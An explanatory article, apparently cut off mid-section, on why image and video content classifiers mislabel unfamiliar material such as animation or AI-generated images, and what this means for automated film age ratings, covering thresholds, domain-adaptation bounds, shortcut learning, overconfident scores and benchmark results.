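# How content classifiers mislabel material unlike their training data, and what this means for age ratings

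## How a content classifier learns and how age ratings are set

A content classifier is a computer model that takes an image, a video or a piece of text and returns a label or a score for one kind of sensitive content, such as violence or nudity. Social media platforms use these models to filter uploads. Streaming services and regulators are interested in using them for age rating, which means deciding how old a viewer should be to watch a given title, in large part because there are so many titles to rate. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), the UK's independent film and video regulator, reports that it classified a record 1,315 feature films for cinemas in 2025 (BBFC, 2026). It has also begun to use an AI tool to help its staff with a streaming catalogue.

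A content classifier learns to recognise violence from examples that people have labelled, not from a written definition. Engineers supply the examples, and a fitting procedure finds patterns that separate the violent ones from the rest. The classifier can then work very well on similar material, but it may miss scenes it should flag in unfamiliar material, such as an animation style that the examples lacked. One missed scene can be enough to give a film too low an age rating.

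### From labelled examples to a score

A content classifier is trained on a labelled dataset, and the labels are usually crude. *Deep Architectures for Content Moderation and Movie Content Rating* (Akyon and Temizel, 2022) lists fifteen datasets that researchers in this field have used. Six of them have only yes-or-no labels, which mark material as pornographic or not, violent or not, or drug-related or not.

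To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. The model is a long formula that turns the grid into a score between 0 and 1. The formula contains adjustable values called parameters, often millions of them, and training adjusts them until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. A common measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy penalty. If the model gives a clip score p, the penalty is −ln(p) when the clip is violent and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. For a violent clip, the penalty is 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and 2.30 if the score is 0.1. The training program averages the penalty over a batch of examples, works out which direction to move each parameter to reduce it, and moves them all slightly. It then repeats the process with the next batch, many thousands of times.

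The classifier can learn any feature that lowers the penalty, including one that just happens to accompany violence in those clips, because nothing in that procedure refers to violence itself.

Few teams train a whole system from scratch. Several of the systems in Akyon and Temizel's survey pass each frame through Inception v3, an existing network for general image recognition, which converts the frame into an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises it). The team then trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. This reduces the number of labelled clips the team needs, but the system also depends on the images used to train Inception v3, which the team did not choose.

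A model with millions of parameters can match the labels of its training examples and still do badly on others. Engineers therefore hold back part of the collection as a test set and measure the model's errors on it. They usually split the collection at random, so the test clips come from the same sources as the training clips. The result estimates how the model will do on more material from the training distribution, which is the population of content the examples in effect came from. Two of the violence datasets in the survey consist of scenes from Hollywood films. A good test result on those scenes is evidence of how the model does on Hollywood films, but its accuracy on Japanese animation has to be tested separately.

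### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The system flags an item when its score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. Suppose a test set holds 100 violent clips and 900 harmless ones. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Violent clips flagged | Misses | False alarms | Harmless clips passed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
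| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 150 | 750 | 95% | 39% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 860 | 80% | 67% | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 45 | 8 | 892 | 55% | 87% | 0.67 |

A miss (false negative) is sensitive content that the classifier fails to flag, and a false alarm (false positive) is harmless content that it flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes 20 misses and 40 false alarms. Recall is the share of violent clips that it flags, here 80 out of 100. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are violent, here 80 out of 120. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. A system that flagged every clip would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.18. Accuracy is much less informative, because a program that never flagged anything would label 90% of the clips correctly, compared with 94% for the classifier at 0.5.

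Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds 15 more violent clips and adds 110 false alarms. Raising it to 0.8 removes most of the false alarms but misses nearly half the violent clips. F1 is highest at 0.5, but that is no reason to choose it. Someone rating programmes for small children might well prefer 0.3, if staff have time to review 245 flagged clips instead of 120.

Precision also depends on how common violence is in the material. Suppose a children's catalogue has 10 violent clips in every 1,000, and the model at the 0.5 setting flags the same share of violent clips and the same share of harmless clips as before. For every 1,000 clips, it will flag 8 violent ones and about 44 harmless ones, so precision drops from 67% to 15% while recall doesn't change. A published F1 score therefore depends as much on the test set as on the model.

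The score also doesn't measure how strong the violence is. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives high scores to clips that are easy to classify as violent, and a cartoon punch may be as easy to classify as a stabbing. This is a serious limitation for age ratings, because the categories differ in large part by how strong the content is.

### What an age rating is

BBFC ratings rest on published Classification Guidelines. The current edition came into force on 1 May 2024 after a consultation with 12,000 people, according to the BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines. Shaped by you*, and the board revises it every four to five years. In its guide to violence, the BBFC sets out the categories and what each allows on that issue:

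| Category | Audience | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| U | All ages; unlikely to unsettle a four-year-old | Very mild, and justified by context |
| PG | General viewing; should not unsettle a child of about eight | Mild, with only brief sight of blood or injury |
| 12A (cinema), 12 (video) | Under-12s need an adult with them in the cinema, and cannot rent or buy the video | Moderate, without dwelling on detail |
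| 15 | Nobody younger | Strong, without sustained focus on pain or suffering |
| 18 | Adults only | Few limits, mainly where material risks causing harm |

Besides violence, the BBFC's *What is classification* lists language, discrimination, drugs, horror, nudity, sex and sexual violence as content issues, and the advice for individual titles includes others, such as dangerous behaviour. The officers who watch the films also consider context, tone and impact. The release format matters too, because a cinema is more immersive, while younger people are more likely to come across mature content at home.

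Context can affect an age rating more than the acts on screen. In *Wonka*, a policeman repeatedly pushes the hero's head under water. The BBFC found the scene too detailed for a U but gave the film a PG because the policeman is comically inept and the scene is played for laughs. *The Suicide Squad* has beheadings, impalements and bodies torn apart, but it got a 15 because fantasy and dark comedy distance viewers from the carnage. *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* is also darkly comic, but it got an 18 because one of its heroes slams a woman's head against walls and furniture until much of her face caves in. Counting bloody acts alone would very likely give *The Suicide Squad* the higher rating of the two.

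Officers don't judge bad language by the count alone either. *23 Walks* contains seven uses of strong language, more than the BBFC typically permits at 12A. The BBFC's *A Guide to Language* explains that five of them come in one half-comic scene in which a man berates himself, and that the board's research has found self-directed swearing less offensive than swearing aimed at someone else.

At least two officers usually watch a cinema film, while one normally watches a title for disc or streaming. Doubtful and borderline cases go to more senior staff. In 2025, the BBFC gave 45% of cinema films a 15, 35% a 12A and only 4% an 18. Because 18s are so rare, accuracy can mislead here as it does in the clip example. A tool that never issued an 18 would misrate only about fifty films a year as a result, but those are the films least suitable for children.

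### From a video file to a rating

An automated system must first reduce the video to an amount that a model can process. *Forgotten Island*, an animated film that the BBFC classified in October 2026, runs for 109 minutes, or about 157,000 frames at the usual 24 frames a second. Sampling one frame a second leaves about 6,500, so the model doesn't receive any gore that appears only between two samples. The system gives the model the soundtrack and the dialogue separately, often with the dialogue as subtitles.

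The choice of inputs limits which issues the system can detect. *CineSubBench* (2026) tests language models on film subtitles, and one of its tasks is to predict each country's age rating from the subtitles alone. Its instructions tell the model not to invent content that the subtitles don't support, and to be conservative where the evidence would have to be visual. Those instructions are sensible, but even a very good model can't detect a silent stabbing from subtitles.

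The next step is tagging. A useful tag records what the issue is, when it occurs and how strong it is. The BBFC's content advice for *Forgotten Island* (2026) gives an idea of how much detail a rater wants. It lists punches and kicks, "often in a slapstick context"; occasional stylised blood spurts; capture and threats, with reassuring outcomes; and children playing with bladed weapons. Half of this describes how the film treats an act, which a yes-or-no label cannot record. Of the fifteen datasets that Akyon and Temizel list, only one grades severity on a scale from mild to severe, and it covers scripts, not pictures.

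The final step is to turn the tags into a rating. The simplest rule gives the film the category its strongest tag requires, which makes the rating very sensitive to tagging errors. A 100-minute film contains 600 ten-second clips, and at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier from the table flags about 4.4% of harmless clips as violent. An entirely harmless film would get about 27 violence tags, and the rule would over-rate it, meaning it would give the film a higher rating than the standard requires.

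Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or requiring several tags before the rating goes up, but both make under-rating more likely, especially where a 15 depends on a single scene. The risk is lower for a film with several strong scenes. If errors were independent and recall were 80%, the chance of missing all of five strong scenes would be about 0.03%. The real chance is usually higher because scenes from one film share lighting, effects and drawing style, so a model that misses one is more likely to miss the others. The other option is to have a person review the flagged scenes, which catches false alarms but not misses, unless that person also watches the rest of the film.

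Systems mainly use learned models for tagging. One system in Akyon and Temizel's survey uses learned classifiers to assess frames for nudity and violence, then a rule-based component makes the decision. A learned model can also assign the rating itself. *Video-Based MPAA Rating Prediction* (2025) presents a model that outputs a US film rating (G, PG, PG-13 or R) directly from video, using 323 clips between 11 and 25 seconds long. When a rating from such a model looks wrong, reviewers have no rule to read and no list of tags to check against the film. Clips this short can show a punch but can hardly convey the tone of a whole film, which weighed heavily in the BBFC's decisions above.

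### Rating tools that do not learn

Some of the best-known automated rating tools, as their operators describe them, don't use a learned classifier. The word "tool" covers systems both with and without one. Australian Classification's *Industry classifications* defines a classification tool as a questionnaire, computer program or other interface through which a person or an artificial intelligence classifies content. Australia has approved four: one for mobile and online games, and one each from Netflix, Amazon and the company Spherex for films and television.

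The games tool belongs to the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a group of rating authorities. A developer fills in a questionnaire about the game, and fixed rules for each authority immediately produce the rating for its territory. According to IARC's *FAQs*, no authority reviews the product before release, so the initial rating depends entirely on the developer's answers, although authorities can change it later. In Kijkwijzer, the Dutch system for film and television, a trained coder watches the production and answers sixty questions, and a program calculates the classification.

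Netflix's system, like Kijkwijzer's, relies on people to watch the material and uses software only for the last step. The BBFC (2019) described it as manual tagging together with an automated rating algorithm. Roseveare (2020) reported in *Netflix adds BBFC rating to all UK content* that Netflix staff watched the entire UK catalogue and tagged sex, violence and foul language. The algorithm used those tags to work out the ratings.

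Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) compared the tool's ratings with those of the national Classification Board on 127 randomly chosen titles. The ratings matched on 117, and the tool rated five titles one category higher and five one category lower. The 92% match rate is respectable, but if the tool drew on human tags, as seems likely, the figure measures how well a rule works on human observations and is no evidence that a model could find violence in the video by itself. The pilot could also count a rating one category too high as "broadly consistent" in a borderline case, but never one that was too low, because that would not protect viewers adequately.

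Before that evaluation, auditors had checked 119 other titles, most of them hand-picked, for patterns of over- or under-assessing some element, and Netflix had adjusted the tool's logic in response. Written rules can be edited this way. To correct a learned classifier, which has no explicit rule about violence to edit, engineers have to find out what it gets wrong, then collect and label more examples of that material.

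## Why errors concentrate on unfamiliar content

A classifier trained and tested on Hollywood films may do well on Japanese animation, since a drawn punch shares some features with a filmed one. But neither its training nor its test result guarantees that it will.

### What a good test result promises

The theory separates two error rates. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training distribution the source, S, and the material met in use the target, T. If h(x) is the classifier's label for a clip x, and f(x) is the correct label, the two expected errors are:

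- Source error: ε_S(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ f_S(x), when x comes from S.
- Target error: ε_T(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ f_T(x), when x comes from T.

An ordinary test set estimates the source error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error measured on n randomly chosen test clips is within √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n) of the true error, with probability at least 1 − δ. The invented classifier in the previous section made 60 errors on 1,000 clips at a threshold of 0.5. For n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the formula gives 4.3 percentage points, so the classifier's true source error is very likely between 1.7% and 10.3%. But as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out, the inequality doesn't hold when the test clips come from one distribution and the clips in use from another, so adding more Hollywood clips to the test narrows the range only for Hollywood films.

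The gap between the two errors can be large even if the classifier treats each kind of material exactly as it did before. Suppose it mislabels 2% of live-action clips and 50% of animated ones, and animation makes up 1% of the training distribution but 30% of a streaming catalogue:

- Source error: 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 50% = 2.5%
- Target error: 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 50% = 16.4%

The same sum helps to explain why errors concentrate on unfamiliar content. Classifying every animated clip correctly would lower the source error by only half a percentage point, about as much as cutting the live-action error from 2% to 1.5%. Training therefore lowers the source error very little by improving accuracy on rare material, and not at all by improving it on material that the collection lacks.

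A better training procedure can't remove this difficulty by itself. Suppose 100 animated clips are unlike anything in the training set, and two versions of the correct labels agree on every training example but disagree on all 100 clips. The training data are identical in both cases, so the procedure produces the same classifier. Its label for each clip can be correct under at most one version, so it must make at least 50 errors under one version or the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that no method that learns only from the training data can guarantee a low error under both versions.

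Any guarantee about a classifier's error on new material requires an assumption about how that material should be labeled. For example, it is reasonable to assume that a stabbing counts as violent whether it is filmed or drawn.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues derived the best-known result of this kind. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

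The ordinary test measures the source error. Two classifiers of the same type may disagree with each other at different rates on source clips and target clips. The divergence, d, is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any such pair. λ is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier of that type can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier of that type does well on both kinds of material.

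The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target.

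With a source error of 6%, ½d of 10 points and λ of 4%, the target error can't exceed 20%. That guarantee would be useful, but the figures are rarely this low. Ben-David and colleagues show that engineers can estimate a simpler version of the divergence without labels for violence, by training a second classifier to tell source clips from target clips. If it mistakes 45% of each for the other, half the divergence is 10 points. If it mistakes only 5% of each, half the divergence is 90 points and, with the same source error and λ, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. Cartoons are easy to tell from live action, so the bound will usually be useless for animation, even if the violence classifier works well on cartoons.

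The sampling term can be just as bad. It depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. With a VC dimension of 1,000, which is small by modern standards, and 100,000 unlabelled clips from each side, this term alone is almost 200 percentage points.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, explain why such bounds are usually vacuous. The bounds have to hold for every classifier of a given type, not just the one in use, and for the least favourable correct labels possible. The divergence is also often infeasible to compute, because this requires a search over all pairs of classifiers. One can add that λ depends on labels for the target, which the engineers lack.

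Their alternative looks only at the classifier in use. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with it on source images and disagree with it as much as possible on target images. If the critic's disagreement on target images is still small, the target error is probably low. This assumes that the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's. On eleven image collections, the most cautious version of the bound held in every case, excluding models trained specifically to hide the difference between source and target, but it was far too pessimistic, missing the true error by 28 percentage points on average. Four earlier methods came within 7 to 11 points on average, but they put the error too low in 70% to 88% of cases, which is the more dangerous mistake for age ratings.

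### Changes in look, frequency and rule

"Distribution shift" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The look of the content can change while the correct labels stay the same. For example, engineers might train a violence classifier on live-action films, and a streaming service might then use it on animation that shows a stabbing as a white flash and a spray of black ink. A human rater would call the stabbing strong violence in either style. This is called covariate shift, which means that the mix of images changes but the relation between image and label doesn't. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of image models built around this kind of shift.

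The frequency of a content issue can also change, as when a model tested on action films moves to a children's catalogue. In the previous section, precision dropped from 67% to 15% when the share of violent clips fell from 10% to 1%. The general formula, with prevalence π (the share of clips that are violent), recall r and false-alarm rate f (the share of harmless clips that the classifier flags), is:

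precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

The odds that a flagged clip is violent equal the odds that any clip in the catalogue is violent, multiplied by r/f, the ratio of recall to false-alarm rate. The example classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, so a flag multiplies the odds by about 18 in any catalogue.

| Violent clips in the catalogue | Correct flags per 10,000 clips | False alarms per 10,000 clips | Precision |
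|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 | 311 | 89% |
| 10% | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| 1% | 80 | 440 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 444 | 2% |

To get back to 67% precision in the catalogue with 1% violent clips, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% without losing any recall. The same score would also mean something different: if 90% of clips with a score of 0.9 were violent at a prevalence of 10%, only 45% of clips with that score would be violent at a prevalence of 1%.

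This calculation assumes that the violent clips in both catalogues are of the same kind, which they seldom are. Violence in a children's programme is likely to be slapstick or fantasy, so when the frequency of violence changes between catalogues, its appearance often changes too, and recall can then fall as well.

When a rule changes, the correct label can change even if the content doesn't. Under the BBFC's guidelines, a fight with a brief sight of blood can be acceptable at PG but too much for a U. Suppose a service trains a classifier to flag whatever is too violent for a PG, then reuses it to check a channel meant for four-year-olds. The classifier will still pass the fight because it learned the PG standard. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found the same problem in image moderation, where existing models often recognised risky content but didn't reliably follow a changed policy.

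A change in the labeling rule is harder to detect than a change in the films. Comparing images can reveal that new animation looks different from old live action, but it can't reveal a new rule if the films stay the same. In the bound, a rule change affects λ and not the divergence. If 10% of scenes get a different correct label under the new rule, any single classifier must mislabel each of those scenes under one rule or the other, so λ is at least 10%, and adding more examples with the old labels won't help.

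### Shortcuts

The arithmetic above explains only why training puts little weight on rare material. When a classifier handles thousands of familiar stabbings but fails on one that any viewer would recognise, it has often learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means.

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, gives the usual example. A model trained on photographs of cows standing on green grass learns to associate the grass with the label "cow", and then fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

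A violence classifier could rely on red in the way the earlier classifier relied on grass. Suppose a training set has 100 violent clips, of which 95 contain splashes of red, and 900 harmless ones, of which 9 do. A program that flagged every clip with red splashes would have 95% recall, 91% precision and 98.6% accuracy. It would comfortably outperform the example classifier in the previous section without having learned anything about violence. It would miss every violent clip from a black-and-white film, and it might flag a cookery programme that showed splashes of tomato sauce.

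A randomly chosen test set doesn't expose the classifier's reliance on red, because its clips come from the same films as the training clips and contain the same splashes of red. Training doesn't correct it either, because detecting red reduces the training error as much as detecting injury would, and red is much easier to detect. Real networks combine many cues, so they rarely fail this completely. But a violent scene without blood may still get a lower score, and the classifier misses it if that score falls below the threshold.

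*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of shortcut learning. It also points to related effects in education and animal psychology, so the problem may be common to learning systems in general. For example, a pupil who has memorised the answers to past papers can do very well until the questions change.

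For animation, texture is probably a more important shortcut than colour. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separates photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and graphics, mainly by texture. Photographs keep the fine grain of skin or cloth, while renditions flatten or simplify it. People easily recognise the simplified version, but image models tend to rely heavily on texture. If a classifier recognises wounds partly by the texture of torn skin, that evidence is missing when the wound is cel-animated.

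How much harm a shortcut does depends on the setting where the classifier is used. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses a simulation to compare simple classifiers by the worst error each could have in any new setting consistent with stated assumptions. Two stayed accurate in every such setting, while another reached a 90% error rate in the worst one. This is a constructed example, but it illustrates the risk of choosing between models only by their error on the source data.

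### Why a score can be high on unfamiliar material

Classifiers often give unfamiliar scenes a score close to 0 or 1, partly because of how the final step of the calculation works. A score near 0.5 would be less of a problem, because a person could then check the scene.

A neural network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then converts the logits into shares that add up to 1. With the labels "violent" and "harmless" and logits v and h, the score for violence is:

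e^v ÷ (e^v + e^h)

Suppose a familiar clip of a picnic gets a logit of 6 for "harmless" and 2 for "violent". Softmax gives "harmless" 98.2% and "violent" 1.8%. Now suppose an animated stabbing, in a style absent from the training set, gets −6 for "harmless" and −10 for "violent". Neither label has much support, but the difference is still 4, so softmax again gives "harmless" 98.2%. Softmax only compares the known labels with each other. It doesn't measure whether the clip resembles anything in the training data, and it can't give both labels a low share.

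Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for a very common type of network. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits change linearly. If you multiply all the numbers in almost any input by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the difference between the logits grows in proportion to the factor. If that difference is 0.5 times the factor, the winning label gets a probability of 62% at a factor of 1, 88% at a factor of 4 and 99.3% at a factor of 10. The probability approaches 100% as the input moves further from the training data.

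The theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures, because pixel values have a fixed maximum and can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also measured the confidence of ordinary networks on real images. One network sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and lorries. Its average confidence in its chosen class was 95% on new photographs of those classes, 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of them, and 83% on random noise. When an image gives no evidence for one class over another, the network should give each class 10%.

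Confidence falls on unfamiliar images, but not nearly enough to separate them from familiar ones. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the unfamiliar images of house numbers. Hein and colleagues largely fixed the problem for noise by training the network to be unsure about noisy images, which lowered its confidence on noise to 10%. After the same training, its confidence on photographs of other, related objects was still 76%. This matters for film because an unfamiliar drawing style resembles familiar drawings much more than it resembles noise.

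Confident misses are the worst errors for an age rating. If a service sends its staff only scenes that score between 0.3 and 0.7, they won't see the animated stabbing that scored 0.018 for violence. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) also advises against relying on confidence scores alone to detect failures. It studies toxicity classifiers for text that, like several of the film systems above, work on embeddings from another model. Small updates to that other model can break the classifier without any visible sign, even when the content stays the same.

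### Whether larger pretrained models remove the problem

Much of the evidence about shortcuts and confidence comes from small networks, or from models trained on a single collection of photographs. Current systems often start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, including many cartoons, so the problem might disappear as models and training sets grow.

Early results encouraged that hope. CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, did far better than its predecessors on sketches and other test sets meant to be unfamiliar. But those test images, or near copies of them, might have been in the training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to the test sets, and performance didn't drop significantly.

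Mayilvahanan and colleagues then found that the pruned training set still contained at least 11 million renditions in styles similar to those of the test images, though they weren't copies. The team filtered a web collection down to 57 million images, almost all photographs, and trained CLIP on them from scratch. They then compared how well this model and versions trained on equally large sets that included renditions could name the object in a picture.

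| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions more than doubled once the training set included them, while accuracy on photographs barely fell. The model trained only on photographs also did much worse on renditions than one trained on a random web sample of equal size, and the ratio between their accuracies stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. Because the team controlled what each model saw, this is strong evidence that CLIP's apparent robustness came largely from having seen similar styles. Some learning did transfer from photographs, since a model that had seen more of them needed fewer renditions to reach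 a given accuracy on renditions. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) likewise found that a diverse mix of styles in the training data is critical.

If web-trained models have seen most styles, testing them on unfamiliar content requires images that are rare on the web. Li and colleagues applied six artificial distortions to ordinary photographs, such as rebuilding each picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. A large model that had scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs, choosing among sixteen kinds of object, scored between 24.6% and 88.2% depending on the distortion. After further training on distorted examples, the same model scored between 67.4% and 97.8%, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify most of the objects.

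The best counterevidence comes from the same experiment, in which Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best of these people on most of the distortions, although people had been far ahead only a few years earlier. Large models have clearly become better at handling the unexpected, and it would be unfair to compare them with a perfect rater. But the comparison with people only partly applies to films, because stickers and mosaics hide an object from people too, whereas a viewer who has never seen a particular animation style can still tell that one character has stabbed another.

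Shortcuts also persist after pretraining. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions about images that GPT-4o, a large commercial model, had answered wrongly because of a misleading association, then added artificial variants. The best of fifteen large models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. Because the questions were based on one model's mistakes, this figure doesn't estimate how often large models fail on ordinary images, and newer models may well do better. Training on examples of misleading associations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement apparently extended to kinds the model hadn't seen. This is more encouraging than the result for distortions.

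*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns monitors built on Google's language models, reports that large-scale pretraining has generally improved robustness, but that modern language models are still vulnerable to many of the shifts in data they meet in use. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that models combining images and text may degrade sharply on charts, medical images or unusual lighting. In a recent competition on classifying the safety of text, a pretrained multilingual model scored 0.834 on validation data like its training set but 0.448 on test data from a different distribution (*Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, 2026).

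Pretraining makes much more content familiar, but it doesn't change what engineers can conclude from a test result. In film ratings, a web-trained network may represent anime well, while the small classifier on top of it has learned "violent" only from live-action scenes. The embedding then records that the picture is a cartoon of a man with a sword, but no labelled example has connected that kind of embedding with violence. Whether the classifier labels the scene correctly depends on how similar the network's embeddings of drawn and filmed violence are, which engineers have to measure.

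### A failure that the average hides

Suppose a service tests its classifier on a hypothetical set of 1,000 scenes that should all be flagged. The classifier flags 95% of the 950 scenes of familiar kinds, but only 40% of the 50 in styles missing from its training set. The expected number of missed scenes is 47.5 among the familiar kinds and 30 among the unfamiliar styles.

| Kind of scene | Scenes | Recall | Flagged | Missed | Share of all misses |
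|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 950 | 95% | 902.5 | 47.5 | 61% |
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 | 39% |
| All | 1,000 | 92.25% | 922.5 | 77.5 | 100% |

Unfamiliar scenes make up 5% of the total but 39% of the misses, and each is twelve times as likely to be missed as a familiar scene. Overall recall is still 92.25%, less than three points below recall on familiar scenes, because so few scenes are unfamiliar.

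Overall recall can improve while recall on unfamiliar scenes stays the same. If engineers raise recall on familiar scenes to 97%, overall recall rises to 94.15%, but the classifier still misses 30 unfamiliar scenes, which are now more than half of all misses.

Those misses are spread unevenly across a catalogue. A film usually keeps one visual style throughout, so the 50 unfamiliar scenes might all come from ten titles. If a title's rating depends on one scene, the chance of under-rating it is 5% for a familiar title and 60% for an unfamiliar one. For a parent whose child mostly watches that style of animation, the 60% chance would apply to most titles.

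Reporting recall separately for the unfamiliar scenes would reveal the gap, but only roughly. A test on 50 such scenes estimates recall to within about 19 percentage points by Hoeffding's inequality, so if measured recall were 40%, the true figure could be anywhere from 21% to 59%. A random test set of 100 scenes would contain about five unfamiliar ones, too few to reliably distinguish 40% recall from 95%.

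## Measured failures on unfamiliar images and video

Measuring such a gap on real material requires collecting thousands of unpleasant images and labelling them by hand, which may be why warnings came well before broad measurements. In *Do You See What I See?*, a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) warned that tools which perform well in controlled settings struggle with unfamiliar types of media. They expected classifiers to do best where training data were ample and the features were objective, such as clear nudity or blood. Later tests suggest that even clear nudity is harder to detect in an unfamiliar style.

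### Real and AI-generated images

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad measurement for images. It tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images in eleven categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator, DALL·E. Several of the categories matter for age ratings, such as violence, sexual content and self-harm, but others, such as spam, don't. About half the images came from LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion captioned images from web pages. The rest were AI-generated images from Lexica, a public gallery.

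Two people labelled each image as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and a third person settled disagreements. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. Kappa measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.47 means the labels agreed about 74% of the time. Some of a classifier's apparent errors are therefore on images that people also disagree about, and an F1 score of 1 isn't a realistic target. But kappa was similar for the real images (0.49) and the generated ones (0.46), so disagreement between annotators can't easily explain a large gap in F1 between the two.

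The team left out images that were impossible to judge, which made up 29% of the generated pictures and 13% of the real ones. The remaining generated pictures were probably the clearer ones, so the gap might be larger for a service that has to handle everything its users upload.

Seven of the eight classifiers cover sexual content. Four are specialised models, including SD_Filter, the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The other three are visual language models, which answer written questions about a picture and can therefore act as classifiers without special training. Their F1 scores for sexual content were:

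| Classifier | Type | Images used to train it as a classifier | F1, real images | F1, generated images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | Specialised | Not listed | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| NSFW_Detector | Specialised | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | Specialised | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| MultiHeaded | Specialised | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| GPT-4V | Visual language model | None | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
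| InstructBLIP | Visual language model | None | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| LLaVA | Visual language model | None | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, which were trained on real images, did worse on generated ones. MultiHeaded, the only specialised model trained on generated images, did much better on them. These results are consistent with accuracy depending on how closely the material resembles the training set. If generated images were simply harder to classify, every model would do worse on them.

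The evidence is weaker than it first looks, though. LLaVA improved even more than MultiHeaded, although nobody had trained it to detect generated nudity. Q16, a specialised model that detects "morally negative" images in general, also learned from real images, but its F1 was lower on generated images than on real ones in five of the nine categories it covers and higher in the other four. For hate, it fell from 0.641 to 0.336, while for health-related content it rose from 0.144 to 0.615. A search for the same keyword can also return quite different subjects from the two collections, so the comparison mixes the effect of an unfamiliar style with that of different subject matter.

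F1 also depends on how common unsafe images are. They made up 36% of the real images and 44% of the generated ones. A classifier with 80% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate on both sets would score about 0.78 on the real images and 0.80 on the generated ones. If the sexual images follow the overall pattern, the drops in the table are slightly understated, and a small part of MultiHeaded's gain comes from the higher share of unsafe images in the generated set.

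For violence, Q16's score fell moderately, from 0.693 on real images to 0.612 on generated ones, as did GPT-4V's, from 0.774 to 0.712. MultiHeaded again improved, from 0.247 to 0.533, but its score was still poor. A service that had tested GPT-4V on real violent images would have somewhat overestimated its performance on generated ones.

The model with the highest F1 isn't necessarily the best one for age ratings, and the same is true of thresholds. On hateful images, Q16 had a higher F1 than GPT-4V (0.533 against 0.423), but it missed 31% of them, while GPT-4V missed 14%. GPT-4V's F1 was lower because it flagged 43% of the harmless images, compared with 17% for Q16.

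### The same picture as an oil painting

Qu and colleagues looked for an explanation by turning each misclassified image into an embedding, sorting the embeddings into four clusters and inspecting the images nearest the centre of each. Many of the generated images that the classifiers had wrongly passed as safe showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style, and many were grids of four or nine smaller pictures. The classifiers rarely missed realistic nudity in the real images.

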